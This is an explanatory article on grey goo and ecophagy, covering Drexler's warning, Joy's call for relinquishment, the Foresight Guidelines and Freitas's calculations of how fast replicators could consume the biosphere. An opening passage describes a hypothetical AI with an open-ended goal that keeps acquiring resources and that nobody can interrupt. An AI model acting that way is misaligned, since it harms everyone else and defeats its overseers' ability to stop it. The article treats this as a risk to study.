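# Grey goo and ecophagy: the debate over runaway self-replicating machines and its lessons for AI

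## Self-replicating machines and why their growth caused alarm

Grey goo (spelled "gray goo" in American sources) is a hypothetical catastrophe in which tiny self-copying machines escape and turn the world's plants, animals and soil into more of themselves. The engineer K. Eric Drexler coined the phrase in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, which popularised nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. Robert Freitas, who then worked at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, introduced the more technical name ecophagy, meaning the eating of an ecosystem, in his 2000 paper *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. He also made the first systematic attempt to calculate how fast such a process could run.

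Nobody has built such a machine, and no current research roadmap includes one, according to *Gray Goo*, an explainer from the nanotechnology trade site Nanowerk. By 2004 Drexler was arguing that manufacturers would not need one. A similar worry has grown up around artificial intelligence. According to the resource-runaway argument, a capable AI with an open-ended, badly specified goal would keep acquiring matter and energy, to the harm of everyone else, because more of both helps with almost any goal. The AI would not need to be malicious or copy itself for this to happen. It would only need a goal that no amount of resources could complete, and nobody able to interrupt it.

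The grey goo debate was about what physics allows, whether anyone would notice runaway replication in time, and whether anyone has a reason to build machines capable of it. These questions all depend on some basic facts about machines that copy themselves.

### What a replicator needs from outside

A replicator is a machine or organism that makes working copies of itself. The copies must also be able to copy themselves, so their numbers can keep multiplying. This definition covers bacteria, horses and people. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), a technical survey of the field, Freitas and Merkle point out that people have lived with replicators for thousands of years and already use them on an industrial scale, for instance to make beer. Self-copying alone is therefore no cause for alarm, and the risk depends on what a replicator needs others to supply.

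Some designs for self-replicating machines work only in a vat of special chemicals. Drexler drew up one in 1991, which Freitas and Merkle describe in detail. It is a tube about 200 nanometres (billionths of a metre) wide and 650 long, containing roughly a billion atoms, which makes it about as heavy as a very small bacterium. It carries its instructions on a tape, and two computer-controlled arms inside the tube build the daughter machine. Pores at one end take in fuel and raw materials from the vat. Copying stops when the chemicals run out, so machines in a spilled drop could not keep multiplying.

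Designers can also keep a replicator dependent by leaving the instructions out of it. In a broadcast architecture, the machine has arms but no stored plan, and an operator sends it each movement as a sound, electrical or chemical signal, so the machine stops when the signals stop. People can use an autoproductive machine to make a copy of itself, but only if they supply both the instructions and the materials. An ordinary machine shop comes close, since its lathes and mills can cut the parts for more lathes and mills if somebody brings in the drawings and the steel.

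A free-range replicator copies itself in the open environment, using materials it finds there and instructions it carries with it. Living things are the only examples, and even they are more selective than a grey goo machine, which would have to digest nearly everything alive. Freitas notes that the fastest bacteria copy themselves every 15 to 20 minutes, but only on certain foods and within narrow ranges of temperature and acidity.

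### The arithmetic of copying

Suppose the replicators present at the start have a total mass M0, and all of them are busy making more. Call the replication time T: the time a replicator takes to produce its own mass. After a time t the total mass is

M(t) = M0·e^(t/T)

where e is the number 2.718..., the base of natural logarithms. Turning the formula round gives the time needed to reach any chosen mass M:

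t = T·ln(M/M0)

In Freitas's formula, the population grows 2.7-fold in each replication time because every finished part goes to work immediately, much as interest can be compounded continuously. If each copy had to be complete before it started work, the population would double instead, and the formula would have a 2 in place of the e. Freitas uses the faster version because it sets an upper limit on speed. He expects practical designs to use the slower method, since it is simpler.

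Each arm of Drexler's tube-shaped machine handles about a million atoms a second, so a billion atoms take less than 15 minutes. At one doubling every 15 minutes, a single machine has a trillion descendants after about ten hours, but together they weigh less than a tenth of a gram. Under the continuous formula with the same T, growth from one machine to a kilogram takes a little under ten hours. Growth from a kilogram to a thousand tonnes takes only three and a half hours more, and half of the thousand tonnes appears in the last ten minutes.

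Because the time needed depends on the logarithm of the growth in mass, every thousandfold increase takes about 6.9 replication times, whatever the starting mass. Beginning with a thousand machines instead of one would therefore save less than two hours. Doubling the replication time, T, would double the length of the whole process. This is why so much of the later argument concerns T, and why Freitas concentrated on what would lengthen it. The growth caused alarm because the mass is too small to see for most of the process, and by the time it is large, very little time remains.

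### Why the growth stops

The formula for exponential growth does not account for food supply. Freitas and Merkle list the conditions under which continuous exponential growth is possible. The replicators need abundant material, energy and information, and they must be able to get rid of waste matter and heat without disrupting their own work. Their position and movement must not limit them, and they must not die too soon or face predators or other external limits. If any of these conditions fails, growth becomes slower than exponential or stops.

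A flask of bacteria shows most of this. If a bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram and divides every 20 minutes, on paper its descendants would weigh several thousand tonnes by the next day. In a flask of warm broth, the count climbs exponentially for some hours, and then the sugar runs low and acids build up. If nobody shakes the flask, oxygen may run short first. Oxygen enters through the surface at a roughly steady rate, so cells that depend on it can add only a fixed mass per hour however many there are, and growth becomes linear. In large industrial tanks, the cells also give off heat faster than the walls can carry it away, so the operators must cool the tank or slow the feeding.

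Ecologists often describe such a levelling-off with the logistic equation:

dN/dt = R·N·(1 − N/K)

N is the number of replicators, R is their growth rate when nothing limits them, and K is the carrying capacity, the largest population the surroundings can support. While N is far below K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is exponential. As N approaches K, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops. A graph of N over time is S-shaped and steepest when N is half of K.

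A lack of space can limit growth just as a lack of food can. Freitas and Merkle cite a study of machines spreading over a flat surface, such as the Moon's, each placing its copies against its own sides. Triangular machines run out of free sides after three generations of doubling, square ones after four and hexagonal ones after five. After that, only the machines at the edge can reproduce, and the total grows with the square of the elapsed time, which is much slower than exponential growth. Scattering the first machines over many distant sites postpones the slowdown, because each colony has its own edge.

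A runaway replicator would eventually stop growing, as bacteria do. But the carrying capacity, K, of a flask of bacteria is set by a few grams of sugar, while K for a free-ranging replicator able to digest any living thing would be set by the living world. Shortages, heat or human action might stop it much earlier, but until 2000 nobody had calculated whether they would.

### Von Neumann, Dick and Dyson

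People imagined and feared machines that build machines long before nanotechnology, but for a long time it was unclear whether a machine could copy itself even in principle. Machine tools are more complicated than the parts they make, which suggests that a machine can only build things simpler than itself. The mathematician John von Neumann answered this objection in lectures at the end of the 1940s, published after his death as von Neumann (1966), *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*.

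Von Neumann imagined a machine floating in a container with an unlimited supply of about a dozen kinds of simple parts, including girders, muscles, switches, and devices that weld and cut. The machine has three units. Unit A reads a coded description of any object and builds the object from the loose parts, using up the description as it goes. Unit B makes two copies of a description. Unit C, the controller, has B copy the description, has A build the object from one copy, then attaches the other copy to the finished object and releases the pair. If the description is of A, B and C together, the result is a new machine that carries its own description. The design uses the description twice, once as instructions and once as a pattern to copy without interpreting it. This avoids the need for a description that contains a description of itself, and so on without end.

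The book's editor noticed that if B makes two copies of the description, building the offspring uses up one and the other leaves with the offspring. The parent then has no instructions left, so the number of machines able to reproduce stays at one. If B makes three copies, the parent keeps one too, and the population doubles. Von Neumann himself had little interest in population growth. When he wrote that the making of machines by machines could become "explosive", he meant that above some critical size, a machine can build others more complicated than itself. He also saw that a random change in the description would pass to the offspring, as a mutation does, though most such changes would be fatal.

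In the terms used above, von Neumann showed that a replicator can work in a vat. He left open whether one could live outdoors and how fast it would copy itself there. He put off the questions of fuel and energy, assumed a container that already held every part the machine needed, and never got to a physical design. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a historical account of the subject, he also gave the machine no means of repairing itself, so any knock from its surroundings could have disabled it.

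Fiction writers also imagined machines replicating outdoors. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* traces stories about self-reproducing machines that displace humanity back to at least the 1920s, but the one closest to the grey goo debate is Philip K. Dick's "Autofac", published in *Galaxy Science Fiction* in November 1955. History of Information's *One of the First Fictional Depictions of Autonomous Machine Self-Replication* (2013) suggests that von Neumann's theory may have influenced it. In the story, engineers have built a network of automatic factories to supply the population through a five-year war. When the war ends, the survivors cannot get the news through to the factories, which go on mining and manufacturing. One character asks whether the network has a built-in limit, and another answers that each factory has to keep to its own district, "but the network itself is unbounded".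 Half a dozen basic minerals have already run out. At the end, a nearly ruined factory shoots out a stream of metal seeds, which sprout into miniature factories.

Dick's factories are working as instructed. They cause damage because their order has no end point and nobody can now withdraw it. In the exchange about districts, Dick observes that limiting each unit does not limit the whole if the number of units can grow, a sharper point than most technical writing of the time made. Because this is a short story, it is evidence only of what people could imagine in 1955.

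The physicist Freeman Dyson brought the subject back to science in a May 1972 lecture at Birkbeck College in London, *The World, The Flesh and the Devil*. He supposed that in the next century people would learn to build a single "egg machine" which, given the right program, would multiply into an industrial complex that could do jobs of any size, from building cities to raising chickens. Rich and poor countries alike could then grow so fast that economic shortage would no longer determine how people live. In the same passage, Dyson warned that the technology, used unwisely, "offers a rapid road to ecological disaster".

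Dyson did not say how the disaster would come about, and he assumed that people would stay in charge of the programs. His main precaution was to limit where the machines operated. On Earth, he thought, people might choose to restrict them severely and let corals and oysters gather minerals from the sea, accepting some loss of efficiency for a pleasant environment. He thought the machines belonged on the Moon, Mars and the asteroids, where they could run on sunlight and rock. Freitas and Merkle count him among the earliest scientists to raise the concern. His lecture also bears on incentives, since the growth that makes the machines dangerous is what would make them worth building. Gaining the wealth without the hazard would require some way of getting the output without free-ranging replicators, and Dyson's only suggestion was to send them off the planet.

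### Molecular manufacturing and the assembler

Dyson's machines were large and made of iron, aluminium and silicon. Drexler's contribution was the idea of replicators the size of bacteria. The idea came from his proposal for a new kind of industry, molecular manufacturing, in which machines would make products by controlling where each molecule goes. Ordinary chemistry mixes enormous numbers of molecules and relies on random collisions to bring the right ones together. Drexler proposed to hold the molecules and push them together at a chosen spot.

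The machine that would do this is called an assembler. Freitas and Merkle compare it to an industrial robot, with an arm that picks up a reactive molecule, moves it into position and presses it against the growing workpiece until a bond forms. One arm that Drexler designed on paper is 100 nanometres long and 30 wide, and contains about four million atoms in 49 moving and fixed parts. The assembler's rough counterpart in nature is the ribosome, the part of a living cell that reads genetic instructions and strings amino acids together into proteins. A ribosome makes only one kind of chemical bond, but an assembler could in theory make several by changing the tip of its tool. It could therefore build in much harder materials such as diamond, though Drexler did not think it could build everything.

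To become a replicator, an assembler would need a supply of energy and materials, machinery to process them, and a tape of instructions with something to read it. Drexler explained this in 1986, then calculated how quickly such a device would multiply.

No assembler exists. The nearest work uses a scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument with a tip fine enough to act on single atoms. Future Timeline (2026) reports that researchers at CBN Nano Technologies have used molecular tools to place fragments of two carbon atoms at chosen positions on a silicon surface. Each fragment is part of the tool and stays on the silicon when the tool pulls away, which avoids an old objection that a tiny gripper could never let go of an atom. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a newsletter review of these experiments, describes a small but growing set of repeatable operations, including removing selected atoms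 and joining carbon to carbon, and states that they "do not constitute a molecular assembler".

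## Drexler's 1986 warning and the first safety rules

In chapter 4 of *Engines of Creation*, "Engines of Abundance", Drexler calculates how fast assemblers could multiply. The chapter is about wealth and explains how machines smaller than a cell could make goods by the tonne. Drexler left the dangers for chapter 11.

### A replicator in a bottle

Drexler started with a list of parts, which Freitas and Merkle reprint. One assembler would contain about a million atoms. The simple computer he included came to roughly 100 million and the whole replicator to less than 150 million, so he assumed a billion to be safe. He based its speed on enzymes, the proteins that drive reactions in living cells, the fastest of which process almost a million molecules a second. At a million atoms a second, assembling a billion atoms would take 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

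Drexler's allowance for the assembler's size is generous, but his estimate of its speed is less certain. The fast enzymes he cites repeat one simple reaction, whereas an assembler would have to follow instructions. A ribosome, which also follows instructions, adds about 20 amino acids a second, or a few hundred atoms. At that rate, a single arm would need about a month to place a billion atoms. A stiff mechanical arm fed by conveyor belts might well be much faster than a ribosome, but nobody has built one and measured its speed.

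Drexler then imagined a single replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals. It makes a copy in 1,000 seconds, the two make two more in the next 1,000, and the population keeps doubling. He compared the growing mass with a ton, then with the Earth, then with the Sun and all the planets. His totals are easy to check. A replicator of a billion carbon atoms weighs about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, and the time to reach any larger mass is 1,000 seconds times the number of doublings needed.

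| Milestone | Doublings needed | Recomputed time | Drexler's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 billion replicators | 36 | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| One tonne | 66 | 18 hours | less than a day |
| Mass of the Earth | 138 | 38 hours | less than two days |
| Mass of the Sun and planets | 157 | 44 hours | four hours after the Earth |

The figures are correct except for the last, which is slightly off because going from the Earth's mass to the Sun's takes about five hours, not four. Drexler added that none of this would happen, because the bottle of chemicals would have run dry long before. A bottle holding a kilogram of usable material would be empty after about fifteen hours.

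### From the bottle to the biosphere

Chapter 11, "Engines of Destruction", considers replicators outside the bottle. Drexler first claimed that designed devices can outperform evolved ones. Because assemblers could build more kinds of things than ribosomes can, he concluded that replicators built by assemblers could do everything living things do and more. He cited the computer industry as a precedent, where early transistor machines soon outperformed the most advanced vacuum-tube machines because they had better components.

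This argument rests only on an analogy. People supplied the transistor computers with electricity and replaced their broken parts, but a machine operating outdoors would have to find its own food, digest it and repair itself, as organisms have done for billions of years. Better components, like those that let an airliner fly faster than any bird, do not guarantee any of these abilities.

In the first of his two examples, artificial "plants" with "leaves" no more efficient than the solar cells of the day crowd out real plants and cover the land in foliage that nothing can eat. This step has the firmest support because it compares things that already existed. Crops typically store one or two per cent of the sunlight that falls on them, while commercial solar cells in the 1980s turned about a tenth of it into electricity. But the artificial plant would also have to use that energy to refine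 raw materials and build more leaves, which no solar cell does.

In the second example, tough, omnivorous "bacteria" outcompete real ones, spread like blowing pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust "in a matter of days". Most of this is assertion. Drexler did not explain how one tiny machine could digest wood, skin and leaf litter, and the replicator he described in chapter 4 lived on prepared chemicals. Particles of that size could plausibly spread by wind, but wind takes a couple of weeks to carry fine dust around a hemisphere, and air takes about a year to mix between north and south. The chapter has no calculation behind "a matter of days". The phrase fits the bottle calculation much better than it fits a planet, because every new machine in the bottle has food within reach.

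Drexler then warned that people who had not prepared might well be unable to stop such replicators, because the machines would be tiny, hard to destroy and quick to spread. He noted that people already struggle to control viruses and fruit flies. He concluded that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers". That conclusion needs less support than the steps before it, because if the whole living world is at stake, even a modest chance that the argument is right justifies precautions. The argument does not show how large that chance is.

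In the same passage he introduced the phrase "gray goo", which he said "the cognoscenti of nanotechnology" already used. The replicators need not be grey or gooey, but he liked the term because it emphasized that machines able to wipe out life might be less interesting than a single species of crabgrass. They could be superior in the evolutionary sense, by outcompeting other life, without being valuable.

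### Sealed laboratories, limited replicators and active shields

The passage on grey goo takes up two paragraphs and a note in chapter 11 of the fifteen-chapter book. Much of the rest of the chapter is about governments that might use the same machines as weapons, and about how to reach the technology safely.

Drexler proposed that researchers should first work with assemblers inside very small sealed laboratories. They would run their experiments by computer from outside, only information would come out, and the laboratory would destroy its contents if anyone broke in. For use in the open, he proposed limited machines that could do their jobs but not multiply freely. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the twentieth-anniversary edition, Drexler (2006) recalled explaining why sensibly designed replicators would require specially prepared materials and be "useful but harmless".

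Neither measure helps if somebody else builds a dangerous replicator, so Drexler also proposed active shields, defensive machines spread through the environment to find and destroy dangerous replicators, much as white blood cells deal with infections. A shield has to be in place before the attack, because a defence that begins multiplying late may never catch up with an attacker that doubles every few minutes. Designers could breed trial attackers in the sealed laboratories and test shields against them without letting anything out. Drexler did not think a ban could replace these measures, because a country that gave up the research would leave the lead to others who might be less careful.

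### The story leaves the book

The book drew little attention at first and received only two major reviews. One was in the *New York Times*, whose reviewer called the book a hopeful forecast and doubted that any of it would happen soon. An article in *Omni*, an American magazine of science and science fiction, first brought the idea to a mass readership in November 1986.

Popular retellings of the idea left out its limits. In Drexler's own example, replication went no further than a bottle, but Frauenfelder's short popular summary of the book describes a blob of grey goo that turns whatever it touches into more of itself "until it consumes everything in the universe". In 2006, Drexler complained that the fastest-spreading versions had simplified and sensationalised his ideas, until nanotechnology came to mean bug-like robots that would inevitably run amok and eat the world.

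His complaint was only partly fair. The omnivorous "bacteria" and the "matter of days" are both in chapter 11, but readers overlooked the condition attached to them, that somebody would first have to design a machine able to live outdoors. Drexler made that condition easy to miss by summing up the danger as "accidents", a word that suggests a harmless machine going wrong. He later dismissed the whole scenario as an "obsolete distraction" in Times Higher Education's *You have been 'grey gooed'*.

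### Joy's call to give up the research

Bill Joy, a computer engineer, brought the idea to its widest audience. He had written much of Berkeley Unix, an influential operating system, and was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for the April issue of *Wired*, Joy (2000) described reading *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s and coming away calm. Physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, or not soon, and he turned to other things. In the summer of 1999 a physicist friend told him that electronics made of single molecules had become practical. He reread the book and was dismayed at how little he remembered of its section on dangers.

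Joy also argued that individuals or small groups could do enormous damage with genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Building a nuclear weapon took rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons programmes tended to need large-scale facilities, but he thought the new technologies would require only knowledge. Copying would multiply the damage, because a bomb "is blown up only once" but one robot can become many. After decades of trying to make software reliable, he also believed that engineers overestimate their ability to design things, and he thought grey goo could come from a simple laboratory accident.

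Joy found some of Drexler's safeguards naive and criticised the active shield most harshly. He wrote that nothing could prevent it from "developing autoimmune problems and attacking the biosphere itself". Immune systems do sometimes attack the body, and a swarm of machines authorised to destroy other machines everywhere is alarming. But the analogy is Joy's only argument, and it does not show that such a failure is unavoidable. Most people's immune systems do not attack them, and he did not explain why engineers could never do as well.

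Joy saw no workable defence, so he called for relinquishment, meaning that people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. He cited as precedent the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons, followed by the treaties against biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. He admitted that the new case was harder. Companies were developing these technologies for profit, and civilian and military uses were hard to separate, so inspectors would need access to laboratories and computer networks on an unprecedented scale. Scientists would have to adopt a code of conduct and be ready to report one another. The precedent is also weaker than it looks, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty but kept running a large secret biological weapons programme, as Russia admitted twenty years later.

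Joy's essay caused a stir even before its cover date. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) called it a landmark and noted that sensationalists had seized on a passage Joy quoted from Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. In October Kurzweil (2000), the inventor whose forecasts had set off Joy's worries, replied in *Promise and Peril* that these developments were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better answer.

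Joy was wrong about the timing. He thought the breakthrough to assemblers "quite likely within the next 20 years", but it had not happened by 2020. His error doesn't settle whether his remedy would have been right if the machines had arrived.

### The Foresight Guidelines

By the time Joy's essay appeared, a smaller group was already writing rules. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded in the 1980s to prepare society for nanotechnology, and its sister organisation, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, held a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. Drexler and Merkle took part. Freitas later criticised the draft rules, and Merkle and Neil Jacobstein of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing revised them. Joy accepted an invitation to discuss version 3.6 in May 2000 and suggested requiring developers to carry insurance, which would give them a financial reason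 to be careful. The public version, 3.7, came out soon after.

The drafters modeled their rules on those the US National Institutes of Health issued in the 1970s for gene-splicing experiments. Privately funded researchers did not have to follow the NIH rules, but they kept submitting their plans for review. The drafters' central rule for nanotechnology is that "Artificial replicators must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". The other technical safeguards mostly serve to ensure this.

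In the vitamin architecture, designers make the replicator depend on a fuel or component that does not exist in nature, and the operators supply it. A machine that escapes can keep building only until it needs the missing ingredient. By 1976 the microbiologist Roy Curtiss had done something similar with a strain of the bacterium *E. coli* that could not build its cell wall unless researchers fed it a particular chemical. The safeguard does not rely on a signal or software to stop the machine, but it fails if the machine can use a natural substitute or if somebody releases the ingredient along with the machines.

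In the broadcast architecture, an operator transmits each step to machines that store no plan. This safeguard required a change to Drexler's original idea. Freitas and Merkle point out that his 1986 assembler carried a complete set of plans on board, as did von Neumann's machine and the self-copying lunar factory that NASA studied in 1980, though nothing about manufacturing requires it. A broadcast machine stops when the signals stop, and because it has no blueprint to pass on, an error in one copy cannot become a trait of its descendants. It should also be smaller, since the computer made up about two thirds of the atoms in Drexler's parts list, and a machine that receives its orders one by one could do without most of that. Builders therefore have an ordinary engineering reason to choose the safer design. The danger then lies in the transmitter, since whoever controls it controls every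 machine in range.

Encryption deals with replicators that do carry their own plans. The Guidelines call for designers to encrypt the blueprint so that any copying error scrambles it. In a good cipher, changing one digit of the encrypted text changes about half the digits in the decoded block, and a scheme that links all the blocks can turn the whole blueprint into nonsense. Many single mutations in DNA, by contrast, do little or nothing, which leaves natural selection with plenty of working variants to choose between. Almost no variant of an encrypted blueprint works, so a machine that needs its artificial vitamin should not evolve into one that does without. Encryption does not protect against a machine that could already live outdoors.

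Dyson commented on the finished text and was most interested in encryption, which he saw as protection against hijacking. He wondered whether cells had evolved something similar to keep viruses from taking over their machinery. He also thought the rules were perhaps "a bit too cautious" but would be easy to relax later, as biologists had relaxed theirs.

The drafters also recommended termination dates. Every copy has to inherit the same calendar date, because if each machine wears out after a day but copies itself every 1,000 seconds, the population keeps growing. The drafters also recommended routing control signals through the whole device, so that no broken-off piece could keep working alone, and having replicating systems keep records that investigators could trace.

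These are all design choices, and a designer who wanted a free-range replicator would leave them out. The drafters knew this, and described the rules as covering most of the risks of normal development but reducing the risks of deliberate abuse only as far as possible. To keep the technology from careless or hostile builders, they proposed restricting the tools of molecular manufacturing, though not its products, to people who accepted the rules. Later versions of the rules might add inspections, laboratory certificates and heavy penalties.

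The drafters disagreed with Joy about bans. They argued that a 99.99% effective ban would leave development to the 0.01% who ignored it. This is a good argument against relinquishment, but it also counts against voluntary rules, which the same 0.01% would ignore. The drafters could add that under voluntary rules responsible developers would still be at work and would know how to build defences.

The rules never became binding. Zyvex became the first company to endorse them, in June 2000, but two of its scientists, Merkle and Freitas, had helped to write them. According to Freitas and Merkle, the Guidelines shaped an amendment to a nanotechnology bill that the US House of Representatives passed in May 2003. The amendment called for a study of safety standards covering self-replicating machines, their release into nature, and encryption. The law as signed required a study only of whether molecular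 self-assembly was technically feasible for manufacturing. Jacobstein (2006) still called the text a draft, by then version 6, in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*.

Neither Joy nor the drafters had quantified the danger. If every safeguard failed, nobody could say whether people would have days, months or years to respond. Freitas addressed that question in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, published in April 2000, the same month as the issue of *Wired* that carried Joy's article.

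## Freitas's calculation of how fast the biosphere could be consumed

Freitas supposed that somebody had already built the machine Drexler warned about, a free-range replicator able to digest any living thing. He thought this would take a long and deliberate effort and was very unlikely to happen by accident. He then asked what would slow the machine down once it was loose. He looked at how fast it could copy itself and spread, whether its food held enough energy and enough of the right elements, and where its waste heat would go, and found that heat mattered far more than the other factors.

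### Copying

The growth formula needs a starting mass, a final mass and a replication time. Freitas started with a single machine of about 70 million atoms, or 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms, a figure he got by combining two of Drexler's four-million-atom arms with a simple computer. The total is about a fourteenth of the billion atoms Drexler had allowed in 1986, and about the mass of the smallest cell that biologists think could live independently. Freitas found it hard to imagine a much simpler machine that could digest every kind of living matter.

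For the final mass, he began with an estimate that living things contain 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of carbon. Since life is about 23% carbon by weight, the whole biosphere weighs about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. He expected the machines to consist mostly of diamond-like carbon, so the biosphere could supply enough for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of them. The formula then gives

t = T·ln(1.2 × 10¹⁵ / 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 76T

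Freitas thought 100 seconds was a reasonable minimum for the replication time, T. At that rate, one machine would multiply into a biosphere's worth of machines in 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours. With a replication time of one second, it would take 76 seconds. To copy that fast, the machines' arms would have to move a hundred times faster than Drexler intended, and they would run much hotter. Heat makes small machines unreliable. Drexler estimated that a sensor measuring tiny forces would be wrong 0.2% of the time at 27 °C and 16% of the time at about 730 °C. Freitas called one second "a rather aggressive and probably unachievable lower limit".

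Errors in the biomass estimate hardly affect these times. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018), the most thorough census of life so far, found about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, half of Freitas's figure. Halving the biomass shortens the process by only 0.7 of a replication time, or 70 seconds out of two hours. Errors in the replication time, T, matter much more. Drexler calculated that a general-purpose molecular factory would need about 1,000 seconds to make its own mass, and at that speed the process would take 21 hours instead of two.

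The two-hour figure also assumes that the machines are always spread evenly through the world's plants and animals, so that every new one has food within reach.

### Spreading

A replicator released in one place has to travel. Freitas estimated the least time this would take as

t ≥ (1/v)·√(4πR²/N)

where v is the speed of travel, R is the radius of the Earth and N is the number of places where somebody releases the machines. The Earth's surface area is 4πR², so the square root is the width of the patch that each release has to cover. For v he used 10 metres a second, roughly the average wind speed and also close to the fastest that a microscopic flyer could manage under its own power.

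With one release site, the formula gives 26 days, which Freitas rounded to 30. The time falls to about three days with a hundred evenly spaced sites, six hours with ten thousand and 40 minutes with a million. He imagined aircraft scattering the machines like leaflets over a city in wartime, and concluded that distance alone could not prevent the biosphere from being consumed very quickly.

That conclusion holds for an attack. An accident would begin in one place, and the machines would take more than 26 days to reach the far side of the planet, because wind does not blow there in a straight line and is slow to carry dust between hemispheres. Oceans cover 71% of the surface, but Bar-On and colleagues found that they hold only about 1% as much living matter as the land, so drifting machines would cross long stretches with little to consume. The time needed to spread would therefore give people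 weeks or months to respond after an accident, but almost no time after a well-planned release at thousands of sites.

### Elements and energy

How fast a replicator can copy itself also depends on the elements in its food. Drexler's theoretical designs used eight chemical elements, and Freitas compared each element's share of the machines' weight with its share of the food. If a machine needs ten times more of an element than its food contains, it has to process ten times as much food, and copying takes about ten times as long. Freitas used the human body to represent living matter in general, and assumed that machines could take an element from soil and rock if it was more plentiful there.

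Sulphur was the scarcest element relative to need. It made up between 3.65% and 7.98% of the designs but only 0.197% of the human body, and even less of the Earth's crust. The ratio between the designs and the body implies that copying would be 19 to 41 times slower. A 41-fold slowdown raises the replication time from 100 seconds to more than an hour, and the two hours become three and a half days. Nitrogen could slow copying up to 19 times and phosphorus up to 13. A shortage of iron similarly limits plankton in the open ocean.

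Freitas treated scarcity as a cause of delay, but his figures imply that it would also limit the number of machines. All the sulphur in living things comes to about 10¹³ kilograms, enough for between a tenth and a quarter of the machines that the carbon would allow. To build the rest, the machines would have to mine sulphur from soil and rock, where it is even rarer. However, the sulphur figures come from designs for three components (a motion controller, a gas pump and a gear), and nobody had designed these to use easily obtained materials. Bacteria copy themselves with very little sulphur. An engineer who wanted a fast replicator would choose parts that needed less of it, so the limit applies more to designs like these than to replicators in general.

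The need to digest everything is a larger obstacle. Freitas thought the highest near-term risk came from simpler machines that could avoid it by living on one uniform, energy-rich material, such as the rubber in tyres or the tar in asphalt. The world's roads hold about 3 × 10¹³ kilograms of asphalt, equal to 0.6% of the biosphere's mass by his estimate, and vehicles would carry the machines from one road to the next. The damage would be expensive but would not amount to ecophagy.

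Machines that eat living things would have plenty of energy. Each square metre of land carries about 10 kilograms of living matter, which holds roughly 10⁸ joules of recoverable chemical energy. Full sunshine delivers at most a tenth of that in an eight-hour day. Burning sugar equal in weight to the whole biosphere would use only about 0.5% of the oxygen in the air.

Rock would supply replicators with far less carbon and energy than living matter. It contains about 320 parts per million of carbon, against 230,000 in living matter. Its natural radioactivity supplies less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, while existing designs for molecular machines need at least 100,000. Most rock has also already reacted with oxygen, leaving little to burn. This rules out the popular version of the story, in which the goo eats the planet itself.

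Machines built from silicon, aluminium and iron could still grow slowly on rocks, using sunlight for energy. Freitas calculated that if they covered all the world's land and converted 30% of the sunlight, they would produce about 60,000 tonnes of new machinery a second. At that rate, they would take 2.6 years to match the weight of all living things.

### The heat limit

Machines that consumed the biosphere in two hours would give off an enormous amount of heat. Freitas applied to replicators a concern that the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko had raised about human industry in the 1960s. In a passage reprinted in *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024), Budyko calculated that if human energy use kept growing at the rates of the time, the heat from it would rival sunlight in less than two hundred years.

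The Earth gets rid of heat by radiating it into space, and by the Stefan-Boltzmann law the power it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. If the temperature is steady, the heat going out equals the heat coming in:

4πR²·ε·σ·θ⁴ = P_sun + P_machines

Here θ is the average surface temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), σ is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, and ε measures how well the surface radiates. Freitas set ε at 0.97, close to a perfect radiator. P_sun is the power of the sunlight, 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts, and P_machines is the machines' waste heat. Putting in the numbers and rearranging gives the heat that the machines can release at any chosen temperature:

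P_machines = 2.8 × 10⁷·θ⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷

With no machines, the Earth in this model settles at 281 kelvins, or 8 °C. At 285 kelvins, the machines can release about 10¹⁶ watts, roughly 800 times the power humanity used in 1998. At 300 kelvins, they can release about 5 × 10¹⁶ watts.

To turn this into a time, Freitas needed the dissipation energy, the heat released for each kilogram of replicator built. Drexler had estimated about 100 megajoules per kilogram for methods that engineers could readily foresee, and as little as 0.1 if every chemical step were almost perfectly reversible. Freitas considered the last doubling, in which machines that have already eaten half of the biosphere eat the other half. Dividing the heat of that doubling by the allowed power gives the shortest time in which it can happen. These are some of his results:

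| Average surface temperature | 0.1 MJ/kg | 10 MJ/kg | 100 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 285 K (12 °C) | 5 × 10⁴ s (14 hours) | 5 × 10⁶ s (2 months) | 5 × 10⁷ s (about 20 months) |
| 300 K (27 °C) | 10⁴ s (3 hours) | 10⁶ s (12 days) | 10⁷ s (4 months) |
| 373 K (100 °C) | 10³ s (17 minutes) | 10⁵ s (28 hours) | 10⁶ s (12 days) |

Machines that waste a thousand times less heat can consume the biosphere a thousand times faster. Freitas knew of no design with waste heat near 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, and he expected machines able to digest every kind of living tissue to be inefficient.

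The evidence on how much energy replicators must dissipate as heat is mixed. Freitas and Merkle later calculated that the bacterium *E. coli* uses about 48 megajoules to build a kilogram of new cells from sugar, while their own first design for an assembler would use between 3,800 and 15,000 megajoules per kilogram. England's *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (2012) proved that every self-replicator must give off a minimum amount of heat, which depends on its growth rate, internal order and durability. The result does not put that minimum near 100 megajoules per kilogram, so a future design could use much less energy than the early ones.

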